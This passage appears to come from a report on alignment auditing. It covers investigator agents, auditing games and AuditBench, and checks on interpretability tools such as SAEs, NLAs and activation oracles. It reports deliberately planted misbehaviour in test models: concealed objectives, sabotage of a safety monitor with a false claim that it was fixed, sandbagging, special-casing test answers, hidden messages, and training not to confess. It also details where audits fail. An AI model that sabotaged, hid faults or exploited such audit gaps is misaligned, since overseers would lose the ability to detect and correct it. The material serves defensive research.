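If Cammarata is right, verification would still become easier. Inspectors could examine a fine-tuned model without first training an SAE or an NLA. They could also compare tools, for example by checking whether the neurons active during the Great Wall conversation support what an NLA wrote about it. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, imagines that if researchers eventually solved interpretability, a near-perfect "brain scan" could watch for deception while a model is in use. The essay also acknowledges that Cammarata may be wrong,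 or may be right about the neurons but wrong about what follows. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) similarly points out that making a model more readable does not yet allow anyone to identify every dangerous behaviour.

Neurons are also only part of a transformer. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that no single tool will work for every part. He considers the MLP layers fairly tractable already, but expects researchers to need different methods for attention and for the running list of numbers that connects the layers. A complete inspection would have to combine these methods and explain how the parts work together. The neurons alone would need millions of labels, more than any human team could write by hand.

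## AI agents that carry out the audit

A thorough inspection produces far more labels, explanations and transcripts than people can read, so AI developers have begun giving this work to AI agents. An investigator agent is a language model with tools for examining a target model. It decides what to ask, which tools to use and what to conclude from the results.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) argues for automating audits partly because they take a lot of researchers' time, and faster AI development means more models to audit and more to check in each. In the August experiment, for example, agents retrained a small model so many times that no human team could have investigated every result.

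Agents also make audits easier to test. When an audit finds no problem, there may be none, or the auditor may have missed it. Researchers can measure how often auditors miss things with an auditing game, in which one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. A person can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors to produce reliable statistics. An agent can repeat the same investigation hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts. If it succeeds in 30 of 100 runs without a particular tool and in 50 of 100 with it, the tool has probably helped.

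### One investigation from start to finish

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In one test, the target model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent is told that the model has a planted behaviour but not what it is. When the agent can only chat with the model, it rarely identifies the behaviour, because it has no particular reason to mention Anthropic.

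The agent can give the target model instructions and question it over several turns. It keeps a research log of its observations and a separate list of behaviours it suspects. In this test it also has a tool that makes the target model write the user's messages. Chat models learn from conversations in which markers show whose turn it is, so a prompt that ends with the user's marker makes the model continue as the user. The target model has learned to hide its secret in the assistant's replies, but it may reveal something about it in this unfamiliar role.

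The tool returned messages such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems". These led the agent to test how the model treated users from different AI companies. The model lavishly praised the supposed Anthropic researchers and gave other users normal answers.

An investigation continues until the agent has written 25,000 tokens, not counting the output of its tools. The agent then receives a prompt to reduce its list to ten guesses. A separate language model compares these with the planted behaviour and records a success if any matches. With the tool for writing user messages, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on a model that had learned the behaviour from documents, and in 14 of 16 on one that had learned it from conversations.

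Allowing ten guesses makes the task easier than a real audit, because an engineer who received ten suspicions about a new chatbot, one of them correct, would still have to work out which one was right.

### The first auditing games

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game for human auditors. For the game, researchers invented 52 biases that might exist in reward models, which imitate human ratings to score a chatbot's answers during training. One such bias was giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents that presented these biases as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly, rather than 47 separate habits. Finally, the researchers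 trained it to conceal this aim.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. After some open exploration, they learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

The documents about the invented biases made up a very small part of that data. Once a team had found them, it could read the full list of biases or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. But there may be no small set of documents that explains a real fault. Anthropic also advises against drawing strong conclusions from a game with only four teams. Since only one team lacked the data, nobody can tell how much of its failure was due to lacking it and how much to skill or luck.

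The best team needed only one researcher working for 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE features that became active until it found one for reward-model bias. Anthropic later found the crucial documents just as well by searching the training documents for text similar in meaning to the same sentence, which weakens the initial impression that SAEs could extract knowledge the model was hiding.

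The SAE did better when the starting point was a recipe for a chocolate omelette. A search based on the recipe found only other recipes, but the SAE showed that features for reward-model bias were active as the model wrote the recipe. Switching these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Interpretability provided information that the search didn't, although the fastest team could have won without interpretability.

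Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same model to an investigator agent with tools for chatting, searching the training data and examining internal states. The agent found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of individual runs. According to Anthropic, it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. In one investigation, for example, interpretability tools led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by testing the model. The hypothesis was correct, but an auditor who finds a habit like this still has to find the aim behind it.

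Anthropic then ran many agents at once and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. If n runs are independent and each has a 13 per cent chance of success, then

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − 0.13)ⁿ

This gives 43 per cent for four runs and 75 per cent for ten. The pooled system did about as well as four independent runs would if someone could always recognise a correct answer. If "many" means ten or more, the system missed some of the potential gain, possibly because the agents tended to make the same mistakes or because the one that combined their findings passed over the right answer.

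Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be higher than they would be in an unfamiliar game. The agents sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not, so they are imperfect substitutes for human auditors.

In another game, run by Taylor and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, human teams tried to identify which models were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, black-box access was not enough. Sandbagging is hard to detect with such access because a weak answer from a model that is holding back can look exactly like one from a model that can do no better.

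#### Looking for saboteurs

Anthropic uses Claude models to write training data and research code for later Claude models, so a saboteur among them could damage its successor. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's usual audit would detect one. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. One saboteur was asked to repair a crashing program that monitored AI outputs for danger. It made the functions that detect deception and self-preservation return empty lists, then reported that the program was fixed.

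The automated part of the audit used Petri, the tool from the August experiment, to produce about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who didn't know which model was which then had two hours to examine the results, and correctly identified all five.

The agent's overall summary and average scores exposed only the most blatant of the three saboteurs, even though the other two had said in some conversations that they intended sabotage. The summaries of individual conversations nearly always flagged the problem, but the agent left it out when it condensed thousands of them into one report. The average scores did not distinguish these two models from the harmless test models, which also misbehaved fairly often. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

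Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have succeeded alone if it had been compared with the released version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less. The result still shows the risk of relying on an agent's final report. An engineer checking a designing system's work should keep the individual transcripts and read the most suspicious ones, even when the summary is reassuring.

### AuditBench

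Success on one or two test models may depend on peculiarities of the behaviour or of how researchers planted it, so AuditBench's 56 models cover 14 behaviours. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a public model, that play a fictional assistant. Some behaviours are easy to see, such as flattering the user in nearly every reply. Others appear only in certain situations. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when its task appears to be writing training data. A model that hides messages in this way could seem normal in conversation but do harm when used to design other AI systems.

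Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional assistant had shown it. Both methods instilled the behaviour, but many of the models then disclosed it. According to the researchers' shorter account, the models trained on documents did so in response to about 51 per cent of test prompts, and those trained on conversations in response to about 9 per cent.

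To make the audit harder, the researchers trained the models not to confess. They had one AI model question another that was playing the fictional assistant, collected the confessions, and had a language model rewrite them without the admissions. Half of the target models learned to imitate the rewritten replies, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The other half learned through Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions, and these models confessed less often. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and combined each way with both kinds of training against confession, which produced four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in all.

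The investigator agent tried each model with 13 sets of tools:

- Plain chat, which was also available in all the other sets.
- Four black-box tools. They let the agent choose the first words of a reply, have the model write as the user, have it continue plain text, or read the results of Petri conversations.
- Three "scaffolded" versions of these tools, for choosing the first words, writing as the user and continuing plain text. An extra language model writes up to 100 varied inputs, collects the target model's responses and gives them all to the agent.
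- Five white-box tools: an SAE, the logit lens, an activation oracle, and two kinds of steering, one towards honesty and one towards confession.

The agent had 16 attempts at each model with each set, which makes 896 runs per set and 11,648 altogether.

#### What the tools added

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with plain chat and in 34.5 to 35.0 per cent with three of the simple black-box tools. With scaffolded versions of those tools, it succeeded in 58.0 per cent of runs when continuing plain text, 53.2 per cent when writing as the user, and 51.6 per cent when choosing the first words. Varied inputs therefore mattered more than the basic technique, which the agent had failed to use well without help.

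The white-box tools did worse than this, and their effect depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | SFT | Almost none |
| Documents | KTO | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
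| Conversations | KTO | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group (the document-trained models with SFT) and 22.2 per cent on the hardest (the conversation-trained models with KTO). In the hardest group, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than plain chat, and none raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points.

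Scaffolded text continuation revealed 86.6 per cent of the behaviours in document-trained models with SFT and 82.6 per cent in those with KTO. This is probably because these models had been trained on descriptions of their own behaviour and could produce similar descriptions when continuing a plain text. Training data would rarely describe an accidental fault. If the dialogues about mistaken users had taught the engineer's chatbot to contradict everyone, it would probably be more like the conversation-trained models, although nobody would have trained it to deny the fault.

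#### Finding opposition to AI regulation

One of the document-trained models with SFT becomes sceptical about regulating AI when a conversation turns to particular laws. The agent found this in only 1 of 16 runs using plain chat. It had little reason to ask about legislation, and the model behaved normally on other subjects.

The SAE tool gave the agent a list of features that were active while the model read 50 general prompts. These included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent then asked the model about AI policy, pressed it on its views, and found that it was biased against AI regulation in particular. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE tool and in 14 with activation oracles.

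In this case, the agent used interpretability tools to find a subject and ordinary questions to establish the behaviour. This is a sensible use of the tools, because a feature for regulation doesn't show whether the model supports or opposes regulation. But internal access was not essential, since scaffolded text continuation and scaffolded choice of first words, which don't require it, each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

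This case may also overstate how well the tools work, because the researchers tuned the tools' settings on 12 of the 56 models, including this one. All 12 had the milder SFT training against confession, so some of the white-box tools' advantage on document-trained models with SFT may come from tuning on models in that group. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model can't tune the tools on it first, because they don't yet know what the tools should find.

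### Why good evidence can lead to the wrong conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool's output without the agent. In one test, they put the output into a single prompt and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In another, a language model that had been told the behaviour judged whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools that did well in these tests did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

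Agents underuse the tools or use them badly. When the agent could have the model continue plain text, it never did so in two-thirds of runs. In document-trained models, it found only about 15 per cent of the behaviours that the scaffolded version of the tool reliably revealed. When it could choose the first words of a reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose of choosing them. The scaffolded tools largely solve this problem by producing varied inputs for the agent.

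Misleading output can also distract agents from investigations that would have succeeded. With access to Petri's results, the agent scored 30.9 per cent overall, worse than with plain chat. It identified a tendency to agree with mistaken users more often, in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17 without Petri, because such behaviour often shows only over several turns. But it found a model's excessive concern for animals in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target model about a third as often, and half of them used some of those questions to pursue ideas from Petri's results, such as self-preservation.

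Steering towards honesty was worse still, reducing the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. An inspector might easily mistake such a confession for a real finding, because the steering seems to have made the model honest.

Even when the evidence is good, the agent may not form the right hypothesis. One model "solves" impossible programming problems by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were a useful clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this behaviour. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. This was the planted behaviour, but the agent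 called it sycophancy.

Seeing that evidence fits a known answer is much easier than thinking of the answer. When researchers show that a tool's output "contains" a planted behaviour, this may therefore be little evidence that the tool would help an auditor find it. AuditBench's full investigations are a better guide, although they measure the tool and the agent together. When a white-box tool fails in them, its output may lack the necessary information, or the agent may have ignored that information.

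The design of the white-box tools probably contributed as well. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle always ran on the same 50 prompts, so the agent couldn't apply them to a suspicious conversation it had just had. It could, however, give the scaffolded tools a hint about what to try next.

### Agents with natural language autoencoders

AuditBench did not include natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them in the original game, on the Claude model with the hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models. Their investigator agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it lacked information about the published game.

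In a typical successful run, the agent first got the model to show one of its habits, such as putting chocolate in a recipe. It then ran the NLA across the response and found explanations that described the behaviour as an example of a known reward-model bias. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA discovered the hidden aim in 12 to 15 per cent of runs without access to the training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs found features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

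The NLA's own training did not include the invented documents, but it began as a copy of the target model, which had been trained on them. Training on general text apparently taught the NLA to express knowledge that was already in its weights. An auditor with white-box access to a suspect model could build an NLA from it in the same way, so this isn't an unfair advantage.

The choice of layer is a bigger problem. The researchers read activations just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read, and might have to train several NLAs at considerable expense.

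The benefit of an NLA also depended on which training data the agent could search. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents that explained the model's behaviour, usually found them quickly by searching for "reward model", and an NLA did not help. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they assumed that the fault came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. An NLA raised their success rate. Both groups had access to the invented documents, so their success depended mainly on where they searched.

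Agents without training data were at least four times as likely to succeed with an NLA, whereas AuditBench's white-box tools raised success by only about a sixth on the most favourable models. This contrast doesn't show that NLAs are that much better. The baseline in the NLA experiment was close to zero, so a modest gain in percentage points produced a large ratio. The agent could also apply the NLA to a response that had just shown odd behaviour, which AuditBench's fixed prompts did not allow. In addition, the target had learned about reward models from documents, and this kind of training made AuditBench's models easier to audit.

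The two experiments also defined success differently. An AuditBench agent had ten guesses at one behaviour, while the NLA agent had to show that the target model knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models. A fair comparison would test the same agent on all 56 AuditBench models with an NLA and with the best scaffolded tools.

The NLA agents' 12 to 15 per cent isn't comparable to the 13 per cent that Anthropic's agent achieved in 2025, because the auditing model and its surrounding program were different, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the scoring to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents discovered, so the result is better evidence that an NLA can connect a habit to its cause than that it finds more habits. Anthropic calls the game a "toy model of misalignment" and interprets the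 results cautiously.

### Planted faults and accidental ones

Researchers planted the faults in all these games, and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that AuditBench's models are narrow fine-tunes, and Minder and colleagues found that such models carry unusually clear traces of their training. A fault that develops gradually during broad training might be spread more widely through the model. AuditBench's main results also come from a single base model and an investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable.

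AuditBench was harder than many real audits in one respect, because none of its 13 sets of tools let the agent compare the target model with its reference model. The engineer still has the old chatbot and can compare the new one with it. The workshop study of model diffing found that such comparisons helped reveal behaviours in the AuditBench models.

The researchers also found a fault that nobody had planted. To check their work, they had a language model scan 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for unintended behaviour. In 20.3 per cent of them, the target model finished its answer and then wrote a reply as if it were the user. Almost all of these cases came from models trained with KTO. On average, 11.2 per cent of the examples in the KTO data mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply, so the models had learned to write both.

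Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate on a special test fell from 66.3 per cent of responses to 0.6 per cent, and the remaining cases were false alarms. An investigator agent that noticed the original fault would have received no credit, because only planted behaviours counted towards the score.

The researchers then compared three of the retrained models with the original Llama, using black-box and white-box model diffing. The invented user messages were gone, but the models now sometimes went off topic or made up facts they couldn't know, such as the number of weights in the fictional assistant. On four instruction-following tests, they kept an average of 95.4 per cent of the original model's performance.

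## How far a clean audit result can be trusted

An audit that finds nothing wrong is reassuring only if its tools describe the model correctly and the auditor would probably have noticed a flaw. Researchers can check both by testing tools and auditors on cases where the answer is already known.

### Testing an explanation

Suppose the audit concludes that the engineer's chatbot checks whether a user's statement is false and objects only when it is. The engineer can test whether the chatbot agrees with a confident user who is right and corrects a hesitant user who is wrong, as this explanation predicts, even on subjects the audit didn't cover. The engineer can also suppress the feature that supposedly represents falsehood, which should stop the objections and leave answers on other matters unchanged. The engineer also needs a control, such as running the same analysis on a network of the same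 design with random weights. If a "falsehood" feature also turns up there, finding one in the chatbot is only weak evidence for the explanation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomised. A probe trained on the activations from 300 sentences of film reviews could still tell positive sentences from negative ones to some extent. Random weights scramble the input without destroying all the information in it, so a probe can recover some.

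An inspector should therefore compare a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a random network, as well as with guessing. According to the paper, this removes some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller. The paper also suggests harder controls, such as a partly trained version of the same model. The engineer can also use the old, sycophantic chatbot as a control. If the supposed falsehood check was already working in that version, it can't by itself explain the improvement.

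Interventions can also mislead. A model may have several routes to the same answer, and when an auditor disables one, another can take over. The auditor might then suppress the right mechanism, see no change and wrongly reject the explanation. The result also depends on how the auditor disables a component. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared setting neurons to zero with replacing their values by resampled ones, and the two methods disagreed completely about the same neurons. An auditor who reports that removing a mechanism stopped the behaviour should therefore also report how they removed it.

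### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-known example of a method that has had trouble with random controls. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with randomised weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. For each feature, a language model read passages that activated it and wrote an explanation. A language model then used the explanation to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. A good explanation would let the model tell correct marks from incorrect ones.

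The trained and randomised versions of the largest model had overlapping scores, but in smaller models the trained version did better. When the researchers replaced the trained model's usual word representations with random numbers, its scores fell almost to chance, so the scoring method does respond to the complete absence of structure.

This is probably because text already has the kind of structure an SAE looks for, since each passage contains only a few words out of a large vocabulary. Multiplying a mixture of a few patterns by a random matrix gives a mixture of the same number of patterns in new directions. An SAE can find those patterns, and a language model can accurately label them "the word *password*" or "a closing bracket". But these labels describe the text, so an auditor who finds a "password" feature in a suspect model may have learned only that the word was in the input.

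Heap and colleagues did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In the random networks, a feature typically responded to one token or a handful. In the trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. They claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that an SAE has found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them in real models. The result is therefore less damaging to work such as OpenAI's on "misaligned persona" features, which relied on changing the features and observing the model's behaviour.

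Interventions don't remove the doubt entirely, though. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used real trained models but froze or restricted part of the SAE at random values. The handicapped SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones, even when the test was to make a targeted change to the model:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | SAE with restricted random parts |
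|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of the written explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One kind of restricted SAE could turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, so it may still have learned a fair amount. The table therefore doesn't prove that ordinary SAE features are arbitrary, but an auditor who reports scores like those in the middle column hasn't ruled out that they are.

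Their other experiment is more worrying for anyone looking for a hidden behaviour. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time, and checked how many of the features SAEs recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs reached an explained variance of 71 per cent, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. The SAEs recovered the common features and missed most of the rare ones. A feature for a backdoor's trigger would be rare almost by definition, so an auditor can't conclude much from not finding one.

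An auditor could train several SAEs on the same activations and trust a feature more if it keeps coming back. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs, though many reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. The stable features accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. This test doesn't replace the random-network control, because a feature that merely reflects the text could also come back every time. Discarding the unstable features could also cause an auditor to miss a backdoor. These features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their explanations mentioned fragments of words far more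 often (39 per cent against 11 per cent). A feature that detects an odd string of letters used to trigger a backdoor might have the same characteristics.

Other methods may pass the control more easily. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a way to find concepts in a model's raw dimensions without training a separate tool. The method found none of 175 concepts in untrained versions of two models, and 11 in an untrained version of a third. Its average scores on the untrained models were still somewhat above chance, at 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 on the trained ones. An auditor can use figures like these to estimate how much of a score to discount.

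### Several explanations of one network

A real mechanism may also have more than one description that passes every test. The logical function XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, including

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas always give the same answer, but they pass through different intermediate steps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to try every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to outputs. They measured how well each circuit could stand in for the whole:

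circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the network agree)

Eighty-five circuits had an error of zero. Each could be read as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a formula and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the formula, such as "A or B", made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked that both gave the same output. They tried only two formulas, and both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements in the network. Evidently, two incompatible explanations can both pass every test of this kind.

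The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Networks that had learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Large language models learn a great many tasks, so there is some hope that the same is true of them, but the experiments were too small to show whether it is.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that different explanations can fit the same network. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict and control what the network does, and physicists get along with two formulations of mechanics that posit different underlying entities. That standard is reasonable for many purposes, but it is less suitable for an engineer approving a chatbot, because two explanations that agree on every test may predict different behaviour on the next input. One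 explanation might be that the chatbot recognises false statements, and another that it recognises famous myths. Both predict that it will correct a user who repeats the myth about the Great Wall, but only the first predicts that it will correct a user who is wrong about a company's refund policy. The practical answer is to find inputs on which the explanations disagree and test the chatbot on them.

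Work in 2026 has extended the finding to language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. There are so many possible circuits that some very different ones must produce almost identical results, and small differences in results don't matter unless the model's decision is close. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights carry out the same function. If so, an auditor can often treat them as different descriptions of the same mechanism. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own circuits and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* adds that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it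 is confident. An auditor should therefore expect clearer explanations of a model's confident decisions than of its borderline ones.

*Explanation Multiplicity* also found that evidence about circuits changed when researchers made different but equally defensible choices in the analysis. This matters more when an AI agent does the analysis, because it can try hundreds of versions and report the most reassuring one without intending to deceive. The agents in the August experiment had to describe their methods before seeing the results, and an auditing agent could work under the same rule.

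*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that it is much easier to certify that a circuit of a given size is enough to produce a behaviour than to certify that no smaller circuit is enough. The first claim needs only one example, however it was found, while the second requires ruling out every smaller circuit. The same is true of audits, where a single example can prove that a flaw exists but not that it is absent.

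### Descriptions that come from the describing model

Tools that turn activations into sentences raise a further doubt, because the sentences may reflect what the describing model learned in training rather than what the activations contain. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined Patchscope, which Minder and colleagues also used, and LIT, which trains a model to answer questions about activations, much as an activation oracle does. A typical test gave the target model text about a country and asked the describing model to name the country's currency from the activations alone.

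Li and colleagues then gave the describing model only the text, without any activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, it answered 64 per cent of questions correctly, the same as LIT and well above Patchscope's 38 per cent. With a Ministral model of the same size, it scored 68 per cent, compared with 61 for LIT and 27 for Patchscope. Someone who saw only LIT's score might have mistaken it for evidence of what the target model knew, even though the describing model could have answered from its own knowledge.

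To test whether this was possible, they trained another model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations. A language model then answered the questions using only the rebuilt text. It did about as well as LIT in most of the six categories, such as currencies (82 per cent against LIT's 79), but worse on athletes' sports (76 against 84). The activations therefore contain enough of the text for a describing model to answer most of these questions from it.

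In other tests, where the two models had different knowledge, the describing model made up answers from its own knowledge when the target lacked it. In an audit, that could hide the fault the auditor is looking for. If a describing model built from a sound chatbot reads the activations of a damaged one, it may report what a sound chatbot's activations would show.

The best way to check that a describing model's answers come from the target model's activations is to test it on something it couldn't have learned elsewhere. In the secret-word experiment with activation oracles, only the target model had learned the word, so the oracle's correct answers must have come from the activations. Before relying on such a tool, an auditor can plant a few harmless secrets in copies of the target model and check that the tool detects them.

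Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have a different safeguard, which is that a second model must rebuild the activation from a text description of it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this tests the wrong thing, because a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to measure the difference using the NLA's own reconstructor. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor had to match an activation with its own explanation rather than with explanations from eight other conversations, and it was right in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then changed one claim in an explanation so that it was false but still fluent, and checked which version led to the better reconstruction. The original did so only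 60.2 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points. That is 1.5 standard errors above the 50 per cent expected by chance, so the reconstructor may have been unable to tell the two versions apart.

The experiment used one public NLA and only 35 altered explanations, and the paper is a draft. The experiment also counted the NLA's original explanations as true, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that such explanations often contain false claims. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two partly false texts, which would make the result look worse than it should. On the other hand, the altered claims were only about the conversation's content, and claims about a model's intentions are probably harder to get right.

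Denamganaï proposes training NLAs to prefer true explanations over close rivals, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) studies whether richer feedback during training would help. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) instead rebuild the source text from an activation and then have a separate, unchanged model answer questions about that text. The auditor can read the rebuilt text to see where an answer came from. This gives a more accurate picture of what the tool does, but the method does not try to recover anything the target model added to the text, which is usually what an auditor wants to know.

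A measure of the oracle's confidence would also help. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating it. The most accurate was to list the possible answers and have the oracle score each one. This suits a question such as whether the chatbot treats a statement as true or false, but it doesn't help with an unknown flaw, because the auditor can't list a flaw they don't know about.

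### What a clean result is worth

Even with perfect explanations, an auditor can miss a flaw. The value of a clean result depends on three numbers. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a harmful flaw. Let d be the detection rate, or the share of flawed models that the audit catches, and let f be the false-alarm rate, or the share of sound models that it wrongly flags. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a model has a flaw after a clean result:

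P(flaw | clean) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If 100 out of 1,000 models have a flaw, p is 10 per cent. Suppose that an audit never raises a false alarm and catches 22.2 per cent of the flaws, the average success rate on AuditBench's hardest models. It catches 22 flawed models and passes the other 78 along with the 900 sound ones. Of the 978 models that pass, 78 have a flaw, so a clean result lowers the engineer's estimate from 10 per cent to 8.0 per cent. With a detection rate of 86.6 per cent, the best that any tool achieved on AuditBench's easiest models, a clean result would lower it to 1.5 per cent.

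False alarms hardly change the meaning of a clean result, but they change the meaning of a positive one a great deal:

P(flaw | positive) = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

If f is 10 per cent, the audit flags 90 of the 900 sound models. At the lower detection rate, it flags 22 flawed ones, so about four in five flagged models are sound.

| Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean result, f = 0 | After a clean result, f = 10% | After a positive result, f = 10% |
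|---|---|---|---|
| 22.2% | 8.0% | 8.8% | 19.8% |
| 51.3% | 5.1% | 5.7% | 36.3% |
| 86.6% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 49.0% |

The middle row uses the average for all tools on the easiest models, which is a fairer comparison with 22.2 per cent than the best tool's result. The starting figure of 10 per cent is invented, and it matters as much as the detection rate. If half of all models had a flaw, there would still be a 44 per cent chance of one after a clean result at d = 22.2 per cent. If one in a hundred did, the chance would be 0.8 per cent, mostly because it was only 1 per cent before the audit.

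These calculations are illustrations and don't estimate the risk from any real audit. AuditBench measured how often an agent identified a planted behaviour, but didn't estimate how often an agent would wrongly flag a sound model. Its agent always made ten guesses, so it would have reported ten suspected behaviours even for a sound model. Estimating f would require auditing sound models without telling the auditor which models were sound. Even if audits of 30 sound models produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be nearly 10 per cent.

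It's also hard to find models that are certainly sound. Sheshadri and colleagues note that they didn't remove Llama's existing faults, so an agent could report a real problem that nobody had planted. Counting this report as a false alarm would make the audit look worse than it was. They also say that nobody knows which of their training methods best resembles the way a future model might acquire a flaw, so an engineer can't know which row of the table applies.

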